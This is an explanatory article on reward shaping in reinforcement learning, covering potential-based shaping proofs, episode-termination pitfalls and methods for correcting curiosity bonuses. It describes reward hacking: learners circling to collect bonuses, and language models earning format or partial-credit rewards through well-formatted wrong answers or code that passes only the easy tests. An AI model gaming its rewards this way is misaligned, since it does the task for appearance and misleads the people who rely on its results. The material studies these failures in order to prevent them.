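# Curiosity bonuses, shaping terms and format rewards as proxy errors, and the limits of policy-invariance guarantees

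## Added reward terms and how they can mislead a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that work through problems in mathematics and programming. Designers steer the program mainly through their choice of reward. They often add a second reward to the one for what they care about, to make learning faster or the output tidier. The added reward might be a bonus for visiting new places, getting nearer to a goal, or laying out an answer in a required form.

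The *task reward* expresses what the designer wants, as far as anyone can write it down. An *added term* is any reward the designer adds to the task reward to help learning or regulate form, rather than because it is part of the goal. The learner trains on the *combined reward*, which is the sum of the two. It receives this sum as a single number at each step, so it cannot tell from the number how much came from the task.

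### A corridor with a goal at the end

In a simple example, a learner can move left or right along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a goal beyond cell 4. It starts in cell 1 and loses 1 point for every move, except the move from cell 4 into the goal, which earns 100 points and ends the attempt. Moving left in cell 1 loses a point and leaves it in place. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), uses a task much like this one, with a bicycle in the corridor.

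The *state* is the learner's situation at a given moment, here the number of its cell, and an *action* is a move it can make from there. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always go right" and "shuttle between cells 2 and 3 for ever" are both policies. The setup is a Markov decision process if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the learner got there (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*). Many bonuses in use break this condition.

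We compare policies by their *return*, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going straight from cell 1 to the goal gives a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 72.9 = 70.19, and shuttling forever gives −10.

The *value function* Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The *Q-function* Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Under "always go right", the value is 100 in cell 4, 89 in cell 3 and 79.1 in cell 2. In cell 3, moving right therefore has a Q-value of 89, and moving left has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 79.1 = 70.19. An *optimal policy* always takes an action with the highest Q-value achievable under any policy. In the corridor, that means going right in every cell.

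The best action in a state depends only on the order of the Q-values there, so an extra reward that raised both Q-values in cell 3 by the same amount would not change the learner's best move. Potential-based shaping, the one family of added terms with a general guarantee, relies on this fact.

### Why designers add terms

Now suppose that moves carry no penalty and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The reward is then *sparse*, and until the learner first stumbles on the goal, it receives only zeros and has no reason to prefer one direction to the other. Choosing at random, it needs 20 moves on average to leave the four-cell corridor and 10,100 to leave a corridor of a hundred cells. Other tasks can be much harder, because a wrong move in a corridor sets the learner back only one step. If a task requires twenty correct choices in a row, each from four options, a random attempt succeeds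 about once in a trillion.

Even after its first success, a learner has to work out which of the many earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Lu and colleagues illustrate it with a soccer game in which a player gets credit or punishment only after a goal, so learning takes a long time when there are many states.

An added term gives the learner something to learn from in the meantime. This is legitimate because the learner's reward is a tool. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* starts from the observation that a designer may do better by giving the agent a reward that differs from the designer's own. It treats the choice of the agent's reward as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to maximise what the designer values.

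Added reward terms fall into a few families. *Intrinsic bonuses* come from the learner's own experience and require little knowledge of the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) surveys them. The simplest keep a table of how often the learner has visited each state and give larger bonuses for less visited ones. "Pseudo-counts" extend the idea to environments too large for a table by counting visits to similar states. A *prediction-error bonus* rewards the learner when a second model, trained alongside it, fails to predict what the learner will observe. This is meant to draw the learner to places it does not yet know, but it also makes the learner vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, in which a source of useless randomness stays surprising forever. Another kind, "empowerment", rewards states from which the learner's actions strongly influence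 what comes next. Nearly all these bonuses change during training. The same state earns a large bonus on the first visit and a small one on the thousandth, so the bonus is not a function of a single step from one state to the next.

*Dense shaping terms* draw on the designer's knowledge instead. They give reward at many steps for apparent progress, such as getting nearer to a goal, picking up a needed object or staying upright. Roboticists used them early. Lu and colleagues mention a robot that learned to press keys and a group of mobile robots that learned to forage. Shaping terms have also had large successes, and Forbes and colleagues cite the video game Dota 2. Most are fixed in advance, but *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, which tested its method on simulated two-legged walking, derived the shaping function from the learner's first experiences with the task.

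Reward terms added for language models look different but play the same role. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. The task reward is often as sparse as possible: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A *format reward* gives credit for putting the output in a required form, such as placing the answer between two markers where a checking program can find it, whether or not the answer is right. A *partial-credit reward* gives credit for passing some of the checks that a full solution would pass, so a program that passes six out of ten tests gets 0.6. A *process reward* gives credit for intermediate steps of the solution. Each of these lets a weak model get some reward before it can solve the whole problem, but a model can also get them without ever solving it,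 through a correctly formatted wrong answer, a program that handles only the easy tests, or a series of plausible steps that doesn't lead to a solution.

### What makes an added term a proxy

Every added reward term is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something else. For example, a term that rewards getting nearer to the goal stands in for reaching it. Getting nearer goes along with reaching the goal in the behaviour the designer had in mind, but the term rewards it everywhere, including in behaviour that nobody had in mind. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The familiar short version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

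This happens in the corridor if we restore the penalty of 1 per move and add, as Klassen does, a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between cells. Each of those moves then earns a net 2 points and a move to the left loses 1, so a learner that steps right and then left returns to where it started with 1 more point. Without discounting, it can collect unlimited points by repeating these two moves, while walking to the goal earns 106 once.

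With discounting, the optimal policy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, shuttling from cell 1 is worth about 51 and walking to the goal about 103, so walking is still optimal. At γ = 0.999, which gives later rewards more weight, shuttling is worth about 501 and walking about 106, so the same bonus makes shuttling optimal.

The failure also depends on the size of the bonus. If the bonus for a step to the right had been 2 or less, the round trip would have earned nothing. Forbes and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to multiply the added term by a weight and lower the weight until the bad behaviour disappears. They object that this may also remove the help the term was meant to give, and that in general it guarantees nothing about the optimal policies. The remedy still raises the question of whether such failures are just misweighting, where the right considerations are rewarded in the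 wrong proportions.

Safe proxies are very rare if they must be safe against every conceivable policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises the return on one can never lower the return on the other. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. For any other pair, some harmful change of policy must exist, but the result doesn't establish whether it occurs at the optimum or anywhere a learner is likely to go. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for narrower sets of policies.

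### Three early cases

In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they added a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. The learner rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm explained, in a passage Klassen quotes, that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

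The geometry makes it plain why. On any closed loop the ground gained towards the goal equals the ground lost, so a reward that counts gains and ignores losses pays out on every lap. If the payment were proportional to distance, a circle of 50 metres' radius far from the goal would earn the equivalent of about 100 metres of progress each time round. It is the corridor's shuttle with a steering problem attached. (Forbes and colleagues retell the story with small circles that earned reward for moving near the goal. The original circles were neither small nor near it.)

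The second case is a soccer-playing robot, which Forbes and colleagues trace to Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designers added a reward for touching the ball, since a player who never touches it will not score. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, because the term rewarded every contact regardless of its result. A good pass earns the reward once and sends the ball away, whereas vibrating beside the ball earns it repeatedly. The bicycle's designers could have fixed their term by penalizing movement away from the goal. The soccer term has no obvious equivalent, so a designer would have to specify what a touch should accomplish, which is much closer to specifying the task itself. Ng and colleagues traced well-known shaping failures to added rewards that were not potential-based.

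The third case, a boat race, fits the pattern less neatly than its fame suggests. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a learner trained on the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

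The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing this to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

By OpenAI's account, the laboratory added no reward terms to the boat game. The targets were part of the game, and their points were the reward from the start, with no separate reward for finishing. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The boat's proxy stood in for the task reward, whereas the proxies for the bicycle and the robot were added to one. In all three cases, the learner could collect a reward repeatedly without getting any further, but the boat is weaker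 evidence of how added terms affect a task reward.

### Two questions about any added term

Before adding a term, a designer needs to know whether it will change which policy is best. The answer depends on the reward and the environment, so a designer can sometimes prove it mathematically before training. *Policy invariance* means that the combined reward and the task reward have the same best policies. In the boat example, the best policy fairly clearly changed, since circling outscored any normal completion of the course. The published description of the bicycle example leaves the question open. Riding to the goal may well have been worth more than circling, and the learner may not have learned to do it.

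The designer also needs to know whether the term changes what a real learner ends up doing, which can happen even when the optimal policy stays the same. For example, the earlier corridor, with its bonus of 3 and γ = 0.99, could have a locked door between cell 4 and the goal that opens only to an action the learner rarely tries. Opening the door from cell 4 is worth 100 and shuttling from there is worth about 49, so the bonus has not changed the optimal policy. But a learner that has never opened the door has never received the 100. It has lost a point on every failed try at the lock and gained a point on every round trip. Without the bonus, it would have lost a point whatever it did, so it would have had no reason to avoid the door. With the bonus, it can keep gaining points by shuttling next to the door and may never get through.

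## What the potential-based shaping theorem proves

Potential-based shaping starts from a guess about which states are promising. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For the corridor, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 in cells 1 to 4. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a next state s', it receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

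A move to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and the move back a penalty. Without discounting, a step to the right between cells now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points and a step to the left earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going right and then left loses 2 points, the same as with no added term, whereas the one-sided bonus of 3 gave the same round trip a gain of 1 point. The bicycle would also have earned no net bonus for riding in circles.

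In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds in general. Whatever potentials the designer picks, a policy is optimal under the combined reward if and only if it is optimal under the task reward. They also proved a converse, that no other kind of added term guarantees this in every environment. For the first result, the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar one in 1975, which he called the transformation method.

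### Why the best policy stays the same

Take one attempt at the task, passing through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping terms alone:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps only the two ends are left:

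γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero. The added reward then comes to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner took. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy a journey takes depends only on where it starts and ends.

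Q(s, a) is an average of returns that all start in s. Shaping lowers each of them by Φ(s), so it lowers their average by the same amount:

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest Q-value before shaping still has the highest afterwards. In cell 3 of the discounted corridor, a potential of 6 lowers the Q-value of moving right from 89 to 83 and of moving left from 70.19 to 64.19, so moving right is still ahead by 18.81.

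Klassen's slides derive the same result from the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the highest optimal Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and moving the next state's potential into the reward gives the Bellman equation for the combined reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution.

The telescoping argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, so the identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls 5 points short of the best under the task reward also falls 5 points short under the combined reward. Both rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order, so potential-based shaping meets the very strict condition for an unhackable pair. It also preserves some deliberately imperfect policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and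 Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for "Boltzmann-rational" policies, which try every action but choose better ones more often.

### A loop between two cells

A small example shows the effect of balancing gains and losses. A learner starts in cell A, from which it can only move to cell B. From B it can go back to A or step into a goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the attempt. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. Under the task reward alone, going from A to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and looping between the cells has a return of 0.

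A designer might reward increases in Φ without penalizing decreases, using a bonus of max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)). Each move from A to B then earns 1, and the move back earns 0. Looping forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, while finishing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the best policy is now to loop forever.

With potential-based shaping, the move from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the move back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. One lap is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so looping forever is worth 0. The step into the goal earns 4 − 1 = 3, which makes finishing worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. Both values are the same as under the task reward alone because the learner starts in A, where the potential is 0. If it started in B, both would drop by Φ(B) = 1, so finishing would be worth 3 instead of 4 and looping −1 instead of 0.

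### What the converse establishes

The other half of the theorem concerns added terms that are not potential-based. According to Ng and colleagues, any transformation other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For every added term that is not potential-based, there is at least one combination of environment and task reward in which it changes the best policy. The theorem does not show that the term does so in the environment the designer is using.

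In the two-cell example, the one-sided bonus is harmless if the goal reward is 5 instead of 4, because finishing is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, more than the 5.26 from looping. It is also harmless, whatever the goal reward, if a one-way door stops the learner from returning to A.

Here is an outline of why a bad case must exist. Suppose first that, for every state s, all routes from s collect the same total from the added term, and call that total −Φ(s). It must equal the added reward for the first step plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranging gives the shaping formula, F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so the term is potential-based.

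Now suppose that two routes from the same state collect different totals from the added term. Then some task reward favours the route with the lower total by less than the difference, and the added term reverses that preference. In the two cells, looping collects 5.26 from the one-sided bonus and finishing collects 1, a difference of 4.26. When the goal's reward is 4, the task reward favours finishing by only 3.6, so looping is better overall. When the goal's reward is 5, the task reward favours finishing by 4.5, so finishing is still better.

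This argument needs environments in which the learner can choose between the two routes. The 1999 proof guaranteed this choice by allowing any state to lead directly to any other. The designer of a maze knows that the learner can't jump between opposite corners, but Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge usually doesn't make terms that aren't potential-based safe. Their version of the converse assumes only that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Potential-based shaping is therefore still the only safe option for a designer who knows that the task is a maze and is unsure only where the walls are.

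If the environment is completely fixed, many more terms are safe, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. In effect, a designer can choose any new values for the states, provided that the previously optimal actions attain those values exactly and all other actions fall short. For example, a penalty of 1 for every non-optimal action meets this condition and is not potential-based. But a designer who could write that penalty would already know the optimal actions and would not need it. Potential-based shaping is useful because it is safe even when the designer's guess about the task is wrong.

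If a bonus is not potential-based, it is unsafe in at least one task. Whether it is unsafe in a given task depends on the returns in that task, which nobody can work out by hand for most tasks of interest.

### Shaping as a first guess

Many learners keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct it as they go. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, a learner that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s' adjusts its estimate by

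α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates for state s.

Wiewiora proved that if both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections. The first learner's correction gets γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the reward, while the second's gets γΦ(s') from the estimate for the next state and −Φ(s) from the estimate for the current one. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s) in each state. Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so this difference does not affect their behaviour.

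Potential-based shaping thus amounts to giving the learner a first guess at the answer. The best guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy, which a designer would know only after solving the task. For the two cells, these values are Φ(A) = 3.6 and Φ(B) = 4. The combined reward is then 0 for moving from A to B, 0 for stepping into the goal and 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76 for going back, so the learner can identify the mistake from the immediate reward.

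Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, notes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but considers the damage limited because the optimal policy does not change. That is reassuring only if the learner keeps exploring. Suppose γ = 0.99, the task reward is zero until the goal, and the designer gives the starting state a potential of −100. Standing still there earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. If a learner whose value estimates all start at zero happens to try standing still first, its estimate for that action rises while the others stay at zero. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will then stand there forever. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 100 points of shaping reward, and so does every other course of action from that state, as the theorem requires, but this learner never tries the others.

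Such cases are worrying because, according to Wiewiora, a learner whose first estimates are too low can take a time to find a goal that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. When the estimates are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each result that falls short of its estimate pushes the learner to something it hasn't tried.

### Potentials that change during training

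The original proof assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Designers often want it to change, for example when a program learns the potential alongside the policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, allowed the potential to depend on the time t as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the learner arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. The sum still telescopes, because the number the learner gains on arriving in a state is the number it gives up on leaving. Every Q-value in a state falls by Φ(s, t), and the best action stays the same.

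If the potential changes over time, the program has to store a state's potential when the learner arrives and use that stored value when the learner leaves. Suppose the learner arrives in B when B's potential is 1, and the potential falls to 0.5 before the learner leaves. If the program looks up the potential again at that point, the learner gains 0.9 on the way in and loses only 0.5 on the way out. The lap then produces a net gain, so the guarantee no longer holds.

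Devlin and Kudenko showed that a learner can settle on a policy even if the potential, and therefore the reward, never stops changing, which some researchers had thought impossible. But shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing the learner's starting estimates, because those are set before training and can't reflect later changes.

When several learners train together, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but it can change which one the learners reach, and some may be much better than others.

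Jenner and colleagues also rederive an extension to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The sum again telescopes, but it leaves a starting term, −Φ(s, a), which varies by action and can change how the actions rank. The learner therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before comparing them. Novelty bonuses depend on everything the learner has seen so far, so they need separate proofs.

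### Discounting and the end of an episode

The γ in the shaping term must be the same discount factor that the learner uses in its return. Parr remarks that people sometimes leave it out, and reward the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). This can be rewritten as

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is proper shaping and doesn't change the best policy. The remainder is a bonus for arriving in states with a high potential, which the learner can collect repeatedly. In the two-cell example, this bonus is 0.1 for each arrival in B, so looping from A is worth 0.53 instead of 0. Finishing is still the best policy when the reward for reaching the goal is 4. If that reward were only 0.4, finishing would be worth 0.46, and looping would be the best policy.

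A second mistake concerns how attempts end. The proof assumes that an attempt runs forever, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Most training uses *episodes*, which stop at a goal or after a fixed number of steps, so the leftover stays in the return. Its value depends on where the episode stopped, which depends on what the learner did.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, one step away from both, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. The shaped reward is higher for the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly all discount factors in use are far above that. The shaping term therefore changes the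 optimal policy even though it has exactly the form the theorem requires.

A single terminal state can also cause trouble if the learner can avoid it forever. In the two-cell example, a potential of −5 at the goal makes finishing worth 3.6 − 0.81 × 5 = −0.45, so looping, which is worth 0, is better.

The theorem still holds for an endless process, where a terminal state is one that the learner enters and never leaves. Each further step there would bring a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s_N), and the discounted sum of these rewards would exactly cancel the leftover term. A program that stops the episode on arrival never gives these rewards, so the leftover term remains.

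Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in, even if a time limit cut the episode off there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the learner had built up. Grześ had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero, but that leaves over the potential of the state before the final one instead.

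For language models, the episode is a single answer, usually without discounting. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaping rewards over that answer then add up to minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. A format reward gives a well-formed answer more in total than a badly formed one, so it can't be potential-based. The same is true of a partial-credit reward that gives a program more for passing six tests than for passing two. A potential could still reward good form halfway through an answer, but later shaping rewards would have to cancel that reward by the end.

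The last premise concerns the learner. Devlin and Kudenko list the conditions under which Q-learning is certain to reach the optimal values: the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and exploration and the size of the corrections both fall to zero. No real training run meets the first condition. The table lists what the guarantee depends on.

| Premise | What the guarantee needs | What can happen otherwise |
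|---|---|---|
| Form of the term | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at every step, with losses for retreat as well as gains for progress | In some environment, with some task reward, the best policy changes |
| Discount factor | The same γ in the term as in the return; if γ = 1, every policy must eventually end the episode | Leaving out γ adds a repeatable bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s') for each arrival in a state |
| End of an episode | Zero potential wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit | The leftover γᴺΦ(s_N) favours endings with a high potential |
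| What Φ depends on | The state; also the time, if the program keeps the value from the moment of arrival; also the action, if the learner adds Φ(s, a) back before choosing | Gains and losses no longer cancel, or different actions in a state shift by different amounts |
| The learner | Enough exploration and training to reach an optimal policy | The optimal policies are the same, but the learner may settle on a different policy |

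## Mathematical results on learned and history-dependent bonuses

Potential-based shaping suits a designer who can assign every state a number in advance, but bonuses for novelty or surprise don't start from such numbers. In the two-cell example, suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the learner gets a bonus of 1/n for its nth arrival in B during an episode. Going straight to the goal then gives a total return of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The best plan is to go back to A after each of the first three visits to B and go to the goal after the fourth. This raises the total return to 2.23 but cuts the task return from 0.9 to 0.48.

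This plan isn't a policy in the sense used so far, because the learner's best action in B depends on how often it has been there, and the state "cell B" doesn't include that count. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that the combined reward is then no longer a valid reward function for a Markov decision process. A bonus from a trained model also changes from one episode to the next, even if the learner behaves identically in both.

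| Added term | What its size depends on | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for an action, such as "go right" | The state and the action | The term must be a difference of potentials |
| Count bonus | How often the learner has already been in the state | The reward must depend only on the current step |
| Prediction-error bonus | The learner's history, through the weights of the predicting model | The same, and the reward keeps changing between episodes |
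| Entropy bonus, which pays for varied choices of action | How random the current policy is | The reward must depend on the action taken, not on how the learner came to choose it |
| Empowerment | What the learner's later actions can bring about | The reward must not depend on later actions |

Devlin and Kudenko's time-dependent potentials solve only part of this problem. They let the potential change during training, but the added reward must still be a difference of potentials, and a curiosity bonus does not have that form. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert such bonuses into that form, offset them later or correct them.

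### Converting advice into a potential

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) considers the simplest case, a fixed reward for certain actions. In its example, an expert wants to encourage moves to the right or down on a grid with a goal in the bottom right corner. Potentials express such advice badly. Suppose the expert assigns a potential of 1 to taking action a in state s₁, and the same to taking it in s₂. If a leads from s₁ to s₂, the undiscounted shaping reward for the step is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no bonus for following the advice.

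Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to write the advice directly as a reward R†(s, a) and have a program find the potential. The potential must satisfy γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), where a' is the next action. Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

This is the equation for the Q-values of a learner whose reward is −R†. The program can therefore learn Φ as a second table of values, alongside the main one, and use the latest estimates as a changing potential:

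F = γΦₜ₊₁(s', a') − Φₜ(s, a).

A potential that depends on the action normally subtracts a term from the Q-values, and the learner has to add it back. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated this term from the potential at the start of training, Φ₀(s, a). If the second table, which stores the potential, started at zero, the correction seemed unnecessary.

They also showed that once the second table has settled, the shaping reward equals R† on average. This should raise suspicion, because a learner that receives R† on average and makes no correction is in much the same position as one whose designer added R† to the task reward, and adding R† can change the best policy.

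Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the 2015 derivation, which starts the telescoping sum at the first step of training. When the learner chooses an action at a later time t, the sum starts at t and leaves the term −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the current estimate. Starting the table at zero therefore removes this term only for the learner's first choice.

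In the two-cell example, suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 4, and a bad expert gives a reward of 1 for going back from B to A. If the learner keeps looping, the second table settles at −5.26 for going back from B, −4.74 for moving from A to B, and 0 for finishing. The shaping reward for going back is then 0.9 × (−4.74) + 5.26, which equals the expert's reward of 1 apart from rounding. The learner values going back at 5.26 and finishing at 4, so it keeps looping. If it first adds the current potentials from the second table, going back is valued at 0 and finishing at 4, so it finishes.

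Adding Φₜ back restores policy invariance, but Behboudian and colleagues found that it undid the benefit of good advice. As the second table learns, the potential of a recommended action becomes increasingly negative. The learner then adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which lowers the value of the action the expert recommended.

Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The learner keeps one table, Q, for the task reward and another, Φ, for the negated advice, and chooses the action with the highest

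Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. In the two cells with the bad expert, going back looks better while ξ is above 0.76, and finishing looks better after that.

PIES is a form of annealing. It works for any advice because the advice eventually has no influence, and the learner then trains on the task reward alone. This assumes that enough training remains for the learner to find the best policy unaided. The designer also has to choose C. Behboudian and colleagues got the best results with a small C for bad advice and a large C for good advice, but a designer who knew in advance that the advice was bad would not use it.

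Forbes and colleagues point out a further limit of the 2015 conversion. The second table can converge only if the advice stays the same, and most curiosity bonuses change over time.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues set out in 2024 to convert bonuses that depend on history, without fading them out. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁. If we define Φₜ as −Uₜ, this becomes

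Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ,

which is the shaping formula. The program never needs to know Uₜ, because it already knows the bonus itself.

Every bonus has the required form in this sense, including the harmful ones, so the form alone guarantees nothing once the potential can depend on the future. The guarantee has to come from the two ends of the telescoping sum. In an episode of N steps, shaping changes the Q-value of an action at step t by the expected value of

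γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ.

The best policy stays the same if this quantity is equal for all actions available at step t. Grześ's rule meets this condition by setting Φ_N to zero and using a Φₜ that the current action can't affect. Forbes and colleagues noticed that both terms may depend on the action if their effects cancel.

Their first method, *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), pays the bonus normally until the last step of the episode. There it pays

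−[F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ].

The last step subtracts every bonus the learner has collected, each scaled up to exactly offset the discounting. In the two-cell example with the count bonus, a learner that makes three laps before finishing collects 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Its last step then subtracts 3.67 points, leaving a return of 0.48, the same as under the task reward alone. Going straight to the goal subtracts 1.11 points at the end and leaves a return of 0.9, so it is again the best plan.

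The proof assumes that no bonus depends on actions the learner takes after receiving it. The learner's next action then can't change the amount still to be subtracted for past bonuses. Count and prediction-error bonuses meet this assumption, but empowerment generally doesn't, because a state's empowerment depends partly on what the learner does later. PBIM also needs episodes that end, since a learner that could loop forever would never have its bonuses subtracted.

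The bonuses in an episode add up to zero after discounting, so a learner that had learned this would ignore them. Forbes and colleagues rely on that learning taking time. The deduction that cancels a bonus comes long after it, which makes it hard for the learner to connect the two, so the bonus can still draw it to new places early in training. The bonus therefore helps before the learner has made that connection, while the guarantee applies once it has found the best policy.

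If the bonuses are mostly positive, delaying the deduction until the end of an episode may lead the learner to assign high value to the start and low value to the end, which is unhelpful when the goal is at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore propose a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the adjusted bonuses and the final deduction both average zero.

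*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious problem, which is that the final deduction grows exponentially with episode length. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 4,500-step episode requires a deduction of about 4 × 10¹⁹ at the end. The discounted sums still balance, but a neural network cannot learn sensibly from a reward that large.

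*Generalized reward matching* (GRM), also from the 2024 paper, lets the designer schedule the repayments. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the learner repays at step t. The converted bonus is

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i)Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over all steps i up to t. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1, and no repayment may come before the bonus itself. Forbes and colleagues proved that every such schedule preserves the best policies, and that every potential-based term that meets their condition can be written as one.

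The simplest schedules subtract each bonus, adjusted for discounting, after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With D = 0, each bonus is cancelled immediately, so the learner receives none. With a delay as long as the episode, the method becomes PBIM. With D = 1, the bonus term at each step is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ, so the learner gains when novelty rises and loses when it falls. A short delay avoids very large deductions, but it also makes it easier for the learner to discover that the bonuses cancel out.

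### Correcting only the harmful part

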